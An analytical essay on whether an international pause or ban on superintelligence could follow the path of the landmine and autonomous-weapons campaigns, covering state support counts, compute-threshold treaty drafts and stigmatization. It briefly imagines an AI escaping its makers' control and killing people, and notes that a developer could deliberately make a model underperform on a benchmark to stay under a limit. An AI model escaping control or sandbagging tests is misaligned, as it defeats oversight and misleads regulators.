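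Another of their examples may be more relevant to governments. Suppose that everyone in a group has a threshold of 1, so each person is eager to act but needs one other person to go first. Nobody acts, because nobody has a threshold of 0. The United States and China would be in this position if each were willing to pause frontier AI once the other did. Support from fifty smaller countries would not help, because Washington and Beijing would be watching only each other. A treaty that bound both from the same day would remove the need for either to go first. Fournes's proposal for a deal between Trump and Xi is therefore more sensible than a plan to collect signatures and wait for a cascade, though his proposal assumes a willingness that neither government has shown.

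### Counting states on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a good test of the one-third rule because campaigners have kept count of their supporters. In early September 2026, a CCW group of government experts finished three years of work on these weapons. By then, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. That is 39% of the UN's 193 members, more than the landmine ban had in May 1997. Seventy of the 76 were CCW members, which is a majority of the convention, since Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists its total membership as 128.

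Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of them a great power, proposed formal negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November. The proposal failed under the CCW's consensus rule. Some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts who draft the instrument may still recommend making it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

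Other counts of supporters are much higher than 76. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, put the number in favour of binding rules at around 100, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) put it at nearly 100. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's coverage, put it at more than 100. The Red Cross said 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October.

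| What states supported | States | Share of UN members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on antipersonnel mines, May 1997 | 60 | 32% | Finnemore and Sikkink |
| Moving to negotiations on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | 76 | 39% | Human Rights Watch |
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | About 100 | About 52% | Khaama Press |
| The First Committee resolution, October 2026 | 163 | 84% | The Red Cross, in Anews |

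These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. The 76 states had expressed support for a specific next step. About 100 is a rounded press estimate of the states that wanted binding rules, made two months later, when more may have stated their support. The 163 voted for a non-binding resolution in a body that includes many countries outside the CCW. Since the CCW has only 128 members, at least 35 of the 163 had no vote in Geneva.

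All of these counts exceed a third, yet no treaty followed. This is consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink, who said only that norms rarely tip below a third. Their condition about critical states explains the result better. The United States, Russia and Israel, all major arms producers, opposed binding rules. The nuclear ban is an even clearer case, because no consensus rule could block it. In July 2017, 122 states, or 63% of UN members, voted to adopt that treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it since.

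What a supporter has done also matters. The twenty states in the suffrage count had changed their own laws, whereas a government can back talks on autonomous weapons without changing anything and go on buying them. Ukraine, which LB.ua lists among the states that supported or were open to a protocol on these weapons, is a partial exception. It is fighting a war in which weapons with autonomous functions are already a concern, so it would give up more than Panama by supporting a protocol, provided that its support lasted.

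The lack of a treaty may be due more to the CCW's voting rule than to a weak norm. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest another test: whether states feel they must justify breaking the norm. When the United States explained why it still needed mines in Korea, it implicitly admitted that other countries now expected it to give them up. Something similar has begun with autonomous weapons. The experts' September report affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. The group adopted it by consensus, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), so even opponents of a treaty did not block that principle. But Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability and ethics.

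It also dropped its references to design and development. A pause on frontier AI would be almost entirely a restriction on development. Governments that would not accept such language even for weapons are unlikely to welcome it for a technology they want for their hospitals, offices and armies.

### Which of the conditions an AI pause meets

No national government appears to have endorsed a general pause on frontier AI. Individual legislators have expressed sympathy, and the British parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement acknowledged a risk of extinction, but neither is government policy. A third of the UN's members would be 65 governments. Governments that support rules on autonomous weapons do not count towards that number, because a government can insist that humans choose military targets and still want its companies to build stronger language models.

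The critical states clearly include the United States and China. The Netherlands and Taiwan are arguably critical too, because ASML and TSMC build or equip the factories that the most advanced chips depend on. If the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports to support a pause, that would matter more than the backing of thirty governments without an AI industry. Norm theory therefore gives some support to PauseAI's idea of persuading a single chip supplier to stop.

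A pause does badly on the harm condition. The feared harm is bodily and would fall on innocent people, but it has not happened, and the causal chain is long: a company trains a model, the model gains dangerous abilities, its makers lose control of it, and it kills people by some means that nobody can specify in advance. Experts dispute every step. The history of smoking suggests that research can strengthen the evidence for such a chain, as it did for second-hand smoke, but those researchers had real patients to study.

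Campaigners could lead instead with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that encourage self-harm. The causal chain would be shorter, and more people would probably join. But a government could answer those complaints with labour laws and child-safety rules while companies kept training larger models. A movement built mainly on present harms might win its demands without getting a pause.

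Grafting offers pause groups more to work with. In many countries, drug companies and aircraft makers already have to show that their products are safe before selling them, and a ban on superintelligence until it is safe would extend that principle. This graft fits the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement well, but it fits a halt to training less well, because drug companies may develop a medicine before proving it safe, and regulators step in when the companies test it on people or sell it. Pause groups would have to persuade governments that training an AI system, like enriching uranium, can itself be dangerous.

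Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument by sociologists that norms presented as good for all people everywhere spread further. A pause does have this advantage, because preventing human extinction would be good for everyone.

Prestige currently works against a pause, because norm cascades depend on governments wanting the esteem of their peers, and a country gains standing by having advanced AI. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument that developing countries sometimes buy high-tech weapons more for status than for use in war. If AI has the same appeal, the desire to keep up with other states will speed up development until campaigners can make holding back look more respectable.

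Even if they manage that, they may not have much time. Finnemore and Sikkink suspected that norms were spreading faster than they used to. Women's suffrage took about eighty years to reach its tipping point, while the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty. The landmine campaign won its treaty in five years. The campaign against autonomous weapons has not followed this trend. It still has no treaty after more than a decade of talks, though far more governments support one than support an AI pause. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people expect, governments would need to agree on a pause at least as fast as they agreed to ban landmines, and none has yet declared its support.

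## Defining what is to be banned

Before a government can support a ban, it has to know what it would be giving up. Officials need a name for the banned object, a way to recognize it, and a definition that separates it from similar things they intend to keep. If the definition is vague, a government can sign the treaty and then decide that its own equipment is permitted. Governments will refuse to sign if the definition is so broad that it covers useful things they want to keep.

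### Landmines and blinding lasers

The Mine Ban Treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to incapacitate, injure or kill. The treaty therefore allows a soldier to fire a Claymore mine by hand while watching a path, but forbids him to rig the same mine with a tripwire, because the victim would then set it off.

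When states revised the CCW's mine protocol in 1996, they used a looser definition that covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near. Campaigners objected that a manufacturer could claim some other main purpose, and negotiators left "primarily" out of the 1997 treaty.

The treaty also left out anti-vehicle mines, even those rigged to explode if someone tampers with them. Armies valued these mines for stopping tanks, so the exclusion made the treaty easier to accept. The United States wanted another exemption for antipersonnel mines that it packs with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines. Other governments refused because the same antipersonnel mine would then have been legal if packed with anti-tank mines and illegal otherwise.

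Governments disagree about whether the treaty covers some anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off. But most mines are clearly either banned or allowed, and a soldier can usually tell which by looking at the fuse.

The ban on blinding lasers is narrower. In October 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, and the protocol does not cover accidental blinding by these devices. It also does not forbid developing or manufacturing blinding lasers.

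In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that early rules work. But blinding lasers were unusually easy to define. Engineers decide during design whether a laser is meant to blind people, so they know from the start whether the ban covers it. Before training a model, an AI company knows much less about what the model will be able to do.

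### Autonomous weapons and human control

Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 by asking for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it was hard to say which machines counted. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that, in automatic mode, detect and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor's approval. A broad definition would include these guns, and few navies would give them up. Britain's military doctrine used a much narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. No existing weapon could do that, so a ban on such machines would not have required Britain to give up any weapons it had.

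In 2013, the British NGO Article 36 suggested asking instead whether a human has meaningful control over each attack. Broadly, this means somebody knows enough about the target, place and timing to judge whether the attack is lawful, and can limit or stop it. A naval gun that fires only at missiles approaching its ship on the open sea might pass this test, but the same software would fail if it spent a week searching a town for armed men.

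Government experts at the CCW spent years turning this idea into draft rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their working draft from that December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it:

- Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including by learning during the operation.
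- Someone should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable or destroy itself.
- A human in a responsible chain of command should assess whether its use is legal.

The experts still needed to say which weapons these rules applied to. An earlier draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a weapon system that can select and engage a target after activation. By December 2025 they had settled on a definition that describes a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The new wording covers a system whose camera, software and explosive are in different places. Adding "identify" also arguably excludes simple mines, which explode when anything steps on them.

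The draft adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human has set the parameters of its targets. Without this clause, a government could argue that no weapon is autonomous, because somebody always programmed it.

Most supporters of new rules now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC wants to prohibit those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict others. The two-tier approach is a large retreat from a ban on the whole class, but it probably improved the chances of a treaty, since a navy can accept it and keep its missile defences.

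The draft that went into the final round of talks in August 2026 contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had proposed prohibiting those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This is almost word for word the definition of an antipersonnel mine. It is a good example of grafting, since most governments have already accepted the principle for mines. The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That would rule out a school bus carrying soldiers, which is a lawful target but may be carrying children again by the time the weapon strikes. In November the ICRC was still asking for a ban on weapons that target people, according to Anews.

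Governments have found it easier to agree that humans must keep control than on what control requires. Turkey joined the consensus on the experts' final report in September but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that the United States also sought flexibility on human judgment. This much flexibility could let a government approve nearly any weapon it wanted.

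Control is also harder to check than a fuse. One of two identical drones may be legal and the other illegal, depending on the orders an officer gives them, so an inspector can't tell which is legal by examining only the drones.

Pause groups could not use human control as a milder demand, as weapons campaigners have. A commander can restore control over a drone by limiting it to a smaller area and a shorter mission. The fear about superintelligence is that nobody could control it at all, so a rule requiring control would amount to a ban until somebody showed how to do it.

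### Three targets for an AI pause

The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Everyone in the industry knew what GPT-4 was, so the signatories did not have to wait for experts to agree on a measure. But "powerful" could refer to a model's size, the computation used to train it or its abilities. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so a rival could not have checked whether its next model would exceed either. It could compare abilities only after training the model, which the letter asked it not to do.

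PauseAI's later limit of 86% on the MMLU test is still largely a comparison with GPT-4, for which OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4%. The limit is numerical, but a model can be scored only after it has been trained, and a developer could stay under the limit by training the model to give wrong answers on the test.

The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, to be lifted only after broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It did not specify who would measure the consensus or how much public support would be enough. That vagueness is normal in a public appeal and probably helped people with very different politics to sign it, but a treaty would have to settle both points.

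A treaty would also need to define superintelligence, and the drafts in circulation do so differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines it as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book by two leading figures at MIRI, defines it as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The second definition captures the reason for the ban, but nobody could safely test whether a system met it.

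The treaty presumes that a developer who exceeds its training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then don't have to prove what the system could do or what its makers wanted. They only have to show that the training run was too large, so in practice the treaty targets training compute.

Compute has a great advantage over the other two targets because developers have to plan how much they will use before they start, so that they can reserve and pay for the chips. A regulator can therefore ask for the figure in advance and refuse permission before there is anything to destroy.

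### What a limit on training compute would allow

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses a treaty draft that MIRI published in November 2025. The treaty would require monitoring for any training run above 10^22 FLOP and ban any above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban post-training (the further training that developers give a model after its main run) above 10^23 FLOP.

Developers can estimate the compute of a language model's main training run with a simple formula:

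Training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This would take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the monitoring limit but below the ban. The company would have to report its code, data and expected compute and obtain approval before starting. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text would be illegal because it would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the maximum.

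In April 2024, Meta released models of these two sizes, both trained on roughly this much text. MIRI would allow a model trained on 15 trillion tokens to have at most about 11 billion parameters. A company could still train a 70-billion-parameter model on up to about 2.4 trillion tokens, though the smaller amount of text would probably make the model worse.

The separate limit on post-training prevents developers from getting around the ban by improving existing models. The longer draft by If Anyone Builds It has the same limits and counts all further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. The owner of the 70-billion-parameter model could therefore add at most 10^23 FLOP, about 1.6% of the compute used in its original training.

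Other groups have drawn the line elsewhere:

| Proposal | Limit in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | 10^12 | Eventual phase-out of the neural network |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | Regulation and required safeguards |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | Ban on development, possession and use |
| MIRI, 2026 | 10^22 | Monitoring |
| MIRI, 2026 | 10^23 of post-training | Ban on the training |
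| MIRI, 2026 | 10^24 | Ban on the training |
| PauseAI, 2025 | 10^25 | Pause on the training |

PauseAI's compute limit would permit the 70-billion-parameter run that MIRI's forbids, although PauseAI could still object to the model's size or test score. Miotti and MIRI both set their limits at 10^24 FLOP, but Miotti's 2023 draft also forbids anyone to possess or use a system above that limit, much as the Mine Ban Treaty forbids stockpiles. The limit in MIRI's treaty applies only to training, so a company could keep a larger model it had already built, subject to that treaty's controls on chips.

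Even a count of computing operations needs rules, because computers can do arithmetic with more or fewer digits, and modern AI chips do far more operations per second at low precision. Miotti counted 32-bit operations. *If Anyone Builds It* would either convert everything to 16-bit operations or count the operations actually performed, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer could not reduce the official figure by changing the number format.

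MIRI would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It* puts an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 16 of them running nonstop would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to reach 10^22. Real training is slower because chips rarely run at full speed. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the reporting limit fairly easily, but would struggle to reach the banned level.

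### Dual use

Antipersonnel mines had no civilian use, but the chips and methods that produce a dangerous AI system also produce translation software and help with medical research. A ban on large training runs would stop some useful systems too.

MIRI proposes exempting narrow applications. Its draft explicitly permits work on medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and would let a technical body authorize special training runs for medicine or safety. *If Anyone Builds It* would allow exemptions above 10^24 FLOP for uses such as self-driving vehicles if two-thirds of the treaty's executive council agreed.

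The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partly useful precedent. Chlorine can purify water or kill soldiers, so the convention permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, in amounts that fit those purposes. A compute limit similarly treats quantity as a warning sign. But good intentions would not make superintelligence safe, and the companies that pause groups worry about most say they want to cure diseases. Regulators would have to base exemptions on a system's capabilities rather than its owner's intentions.

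That is manageable for a model that only predicts how proteins fold. It is much harder for a general model that a company wants to use in medicine, because the reading and reasoning skills it needs to understand medical papers are also useful for other purposes. The exemptions would cover many narrow systems but not the general assistants that people and companies now pay for. Honest advocates of MIRI's limit have to acknowledge this loss and argue that the danger is worse.

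### Efficiency gains

The compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall below the limit in MIRI's ban in about 3.3 years and would need no monitoring in about ten. The unchanged limit would then permit systems it was meant to stop.

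The thresholds in these proposals are provisional. Miotti called his imperfect proxies and expected states to lower them, with a review at least once a year. MIRI's proposal would let its technical body update the limits, and the head of that body could make an emergency change that lasts up to thirty days without the executive council's approval. *If Anyone Builds It* describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

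Governments have reason to be wary of a limit that can change. A state that accepted a compute limit would not know what its companies could train ten years later, whereas a state that joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 knew what it could not own in 2007. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto an update, which protects them but lets either one keep a limit that has become too loose. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets a majority of a fifteen-member council decide, which makes updates easier but means the United States or China could be outvoted.

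MIRI would also restrict research to slow efficiency gains. Its draft covers work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across computers in many places, and on methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for more capable general AI. These restrictions make sense if the limit is to last, but they bring back the vagueness that a compute figure was supposed to remove. Anyone can check whether a number exceeds 10^24, but officials would have to judge, perhaps before the mathematician behind an idea knew, whether it might dramatically reduce the computation needed for training.

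A limit on training would also miss some progress made after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it spends more computation on each answer, which does not change its parameters. *If Anyone Builds It* defines a training run as a process that optimizes those parameters, so its FLOP limit would not count the extra computation, though monitoring chips could help. Miotti's draft mentions better prompting as one reason to keep lowering the thresholds.

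### A target that does not exist yet

Critics can also object that a ban on superintelligence would prohibit something nobody has built. Russia has used a similar argument about autonomous weapons, telling the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions. It said this after armies had begun to use such weapons, so waiting until a technology exists does not necessarily win over opponents of a ban.

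Waiting also makes a ban harder to achieve. Once a technology is in use, people can define it from examples, but they have also bought it, trained with it and come to rely on it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and autonomous weapons fit it well. In 2013 campaigners could ask armies not to start using them, but by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) was citing the weapons' deployment in Ukraine.

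The ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence that states can ban a weapon in advance, but those states knew what they were trying to prevent. Doctors could describe what a laser does to a retina, and engineers could calculate how strong the beam would have to be. Nobody can be this precise about what harm a superintelligence would do or how capable it would have to be to do it, and nobody can identify the training run that would produce one.

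MIRI and its allies respond by proposing a ban that starts well before the point they fear. If Anyone Builds It cites uncertainty about when superintelligence would arrive as a reason to prohibit activities that bring it materially closer. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. None of them was a superintelligence, but MIRI's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP. A government that signed would give up the ability to repeat training runs that had proved survivable, in order to avoid a catastrophic later run that nobody can yet identify.

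## Stigmatizing a weapon and stigmatizing an AI capability

A government can know exactly what a proposed treaty would ban and still see nothing wrong with owning it, so landmine campaigners also relied on stigmatization. Stigmatizing an object or practice means discrediting it so thoroughly that anyone who uses, makes or funds it loses social and political standing. Mines were easier to stigmatize than most weapons because they injured people every day and many survivors could describe what had happened to them.

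### How landmines became shameful

Campaigners began by counting injuries. In the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), a study of how armies had used the weapon, Brigadier Patrick Blagden cited a US State Department estimate of 2,000 victims a month. He also cited a UN estimate that a mine was at least ten times more likely to kill or injure a civilian after a war than a soldier during it. A mine cost about $3 to buy and between $200 and $1,000 to clear. Some of the figures campaigners used were little more than guesses. The State Department estimated that 84 million mines remained uncleared worldwide, but later surveys of mined land suggested that such global totals were far too high. The doubtful totals did the campaign little harm because the amputees were real, however many mines there were.

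Survivors did much of the landmine campaign's persuading. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who lost both legs to a mine, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo on the campaign's behalf. Two American survivors, Jerry White and Ken Rutherford, went with Princess Diana to meet injured people in Bosnia in August 1997. That year campaigners put up Broken Chair, a giant wooden chair with a shattered leg, outside the UN in Geneva. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic describes it as an emblem for the whole humanitarian disarmament movement. The clinic also advises campaigners to warn survivors about the risks of speaking publicly, such as reliving the trauma.

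In 1995 the ICRC, which usually prefers to talk to governments in private, began a public campaign against landmines with a potential audience of over 700 million people. According to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*, the ICRC had never attempted anything like it.

Injuries were also evidence for the legal claim that mines broke the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. Horowitz and Macdonald point out that casualty figures and photographs of the injured strengthened that claim and also shamed governments into acting.

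Governments still had one good answer, which was that armies needed mines. At an ICRC symposium in January 1994, military experts agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. States repeated this at the 1995 conference, mostly without offering evidence. The ICRC therefore asked Blagden, a British combat engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance, to check what mines had achieved in practice. He examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major role in deciding the outcome. He and a group of military experts also found practical drawbacks:

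- A border minefield needs constant watching and covering fire to be of any use, and border minefields had not kept infiltrators out.
- Mines injured the soldiers who laid them and limited where their own side could move.
- Infantry had sometimes walked through a minefield and accepted the casualties.
- Armies claimed that antipersonnel mines stopped the enemy from clearing anti-tank mines, but history offered few examples of this working.

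The experts concluded that the mines' humanitarian harm far outweighed their limited military value. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed this conclusion, including Peter de la Billière, who had commanded the British forces in the 1991 Gulf War. The list was less representative than it looks, because 19 of the 55 came from Peru and Slovenia and none came from the United States, Russia or China.

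Blagden had also set a demanding test for mines, because few weapons decide a war by themselves. He accepted that mines had some tactical value under certain conditions, and he had no access to classified material. The ICRC was not neutral either, since it had called for a ban in 1994. But because of the study, an official who said that soldiers needed mines could now expect a general to contradict him in public.

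In 2004, ten officers met in Nairobi and, according to the ICRC, agreed that no circumstances justified the use of antipersonnel mines. The group included officers from the United States and Ukraine. Two decades later, under Russian attack, Ukraine said it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty.

Campaigners also pressured companies. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had helped make mines or their components, and 17 of them, including Motorola, promised to stop. A company like Motorola gave up little revenue by promising this, because it earned almost all its money from other things.

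Pressure on investors took longer to show results. Norway barred its sovereign wealth fund from owning shares in Singapore Technologies in 2002 because the company produced mines, but the company's engineering arm announced only in 2015 that it had left the business, and the fund was far from the only influence on the company in those years. The American manufacturer Textron is a better example of stigma affecting a manufacturer. When it stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, it said the political environment had made it hard to get approval for sales abroad, which means the stigma affected it through its customers and the officials who licensed its exports.

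### Whether stigma changed what governments did

Countries that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty offer the best test of stigma's effect, because they have no legal duty to obey it. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that the United States would adopt nearly all of the ban, despite longstanding opposition from the military and politicians. *Entrapping Gulliver*, by the political scientist Adam Bower, traces 25 years of American policy and explains the shift as "rhetorical entrapment". Campaigners and sympathetic politicians kept pointing out the gap between what American officials said about civilian suffering and what the government did. Successive administrations tried to soften the criticism with gradual changes, which moved them closer to a treaty they had refused to sign.

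American forces had not used these mines in any quantity since 1991, which may have made it easier to shame the government into restricting them. Obama kept an exception for the Korean Peninsula, the one place where his generals still said they needed mines. Donald Trump loosened the policy in 2020. Joe Biden tightened it again in 2022, then approved a shipment of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Stigma affected a powerful state outside the treaty, but its effect was weakest where officials thought the weapon would help win a war.

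### Killer robots before there were victims

When Stop Killer Robots began, it had no survivor like Channareth to represent it. Its name gave people something to picture instead, but critics accused the campaign of frightening the public with science fiction. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the name's effect on Americans and found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. The name did seem to affect news coverage. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter also found that most of the science fiction references came from journalists and independent bloggers, and far fewer from campaign NGOs.

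In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film depicting fictional victims of autonomous weapons. It opens with a company presenting a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva.

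Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, objected that the film ignored the defences governments would build against such drones. Whether or not he was right, a campaign that relies on an imagined attack has to spend time arguing about whether the attack could happen. The landmine campaign did not have this problem with Channareth, because his injuries were real. The film's attackers are also murderers who would not care about a treaty, although a ban could stop companies from mass-producing their drones.

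Campaigners also make an argument that does not depend on there being victims. In 2024 Stop Killer Robots warned of machines that "dehumanize" their targets and reduce them to data points (Lushenko, 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). On this view, it is wrong for software to choose a person to kill even if it chooses correctly, so better software would not answer the objection. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and humanitarian worker, makes the same case in religious terms, drawing on Pope Leo XIV's call in May 2026 to "disarm" AI. He thinks a decision to kill requires a conscience, which a machine lacks.

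Owuamanam also compares autonomous weapons to poison, which he says states banned because its users cannot predict or limit whom it kills. This comparison is weaker than his argument from conscience because it applies only to erratic weapons, and engineers might make later versions predictable.

Autonomous weapons may already have harmed people. Owuamanam cites a 2020 incident in Libya in which a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, reportedly attacked retreating fighters without a human authorizing the strike. UN investigators described the weapon in 2021 but did not establish that it had killed anyone while operating autonomously. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic adds that civilian casualties have been caused by armed drones and by weapons with AI-based decision support, such as those Israel has used in Gaza. But decision-support systems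 recommend targets to a person, so most proposed definitions of an autonomous weapon would exclude them.

Even somebody who survives an autonomous attack will probably struggle to testify about it. A farmer who steps on a mine knows what hurt him, but a person hit by a drone usually can't tell whether a distant pilot or the drone's software picked the target, and the army that sent it may never say.

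### How firm the opposition to killer robots is

Public disgust matters legally as well as politically. Under the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, people remain protected by principles that include the "dictates of public conscience" even where no specific treaty applies. Human Rights Watch argued that killer robots violated this conscience. Carpenter tried to measure it in a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. About 55% opposed the weapons, as did a majority of the military personnel in the sample. People who were unsure tended to favour caution.

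Michael Horowitz suspected that people would answer differently if they had a reason to want the weapons. In two survey experiments on Americans, he told some respondents that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons, or that using them would protect American troops. Both made people more supportive. Carpenter criticized this work in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), mainly because the scenarios all favoured the weapons, and Horowitz defended it in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Carpenter's main complaint is fair, since voters in a real debate would also hear about malfunctions and dead civilians. Horowitz showed that opposition can fall, but he did not measure how much would remain after people had heard from both sides.

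Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, studied which objection to the weapons mattered most. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Each person read one of five versions, which varied in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and in whether the text said that military commanders would be held responsible for civilian deaths.

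The autonomous drone was unpopular when it had no advantage, but many respondents switched to it when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Naming a responsible commander made no detectable difference. A follow-up survey provided only limited evidence that people who cared about human dignity were more opposed.

This result seems inconsistent with the reasons people give for opposing the weapons. In an international survey that Ipsos conducted for Human Rights Watch in 2020, about 61% opposed them. Two-thirds of these opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% said that they would be unaccountable, and only 42% worried about technical failures. In the experiment, however, a small gain in accuracy changed people's views more than anything else did. Some people may sincerely hold a moral objection and still give it up when keeping it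 would mean more civilian deaths.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall than the others.

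Kevin Young and Carpenter used a survey experiment to study whether science fiction shapes these opinions. In a summary for Good Authority, they reported that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. People choose what they watch, so some of those viewers may already have been wary of such machines.

A campaign can persuade people now by arguing that autonomous weapons make mistakes, but that argument is a poor basis for a permanent ban. *Algorithmic Aversion?* warns that the public might even demand these weapons if they proved more accurate than soldiers. The argument from dignity would last longer, but it seems to persuade fewer people.

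### Making superintelligence shameful

Pause groups rely mostly on warnings of extinction. In March 2026 nearly 200 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, then marched to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism quotes the organizer, Michaël Trazzi, as saying that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could endanger humanity. He added that the heads of the laboratories admit the risk is real. Several did so in May 2023, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

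Landmine campaigners never had an admission like that from a manufacturer. It helps AI campaigners, but it can also help the companies. A mine maker who said his product might kill everyone would have lost his customers, while an AI company that says so also suggests that its product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors and generals.

Pause groups and their allies often compare superintelligence with human cloning and biological weapons, which most people already find repugnant. The comparison is most useful for thinking about scientists. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him within days, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His colleagues could react quickly because nearly all of them already agreed that such work crossed a line. AI researchers do not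 agree on where the line is, and those who advance the technology furthest win prizes for their work.

Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them, then secretly ran the largest such programme in history. Stigma led Soviet leaders to hide the work rather than stop it.

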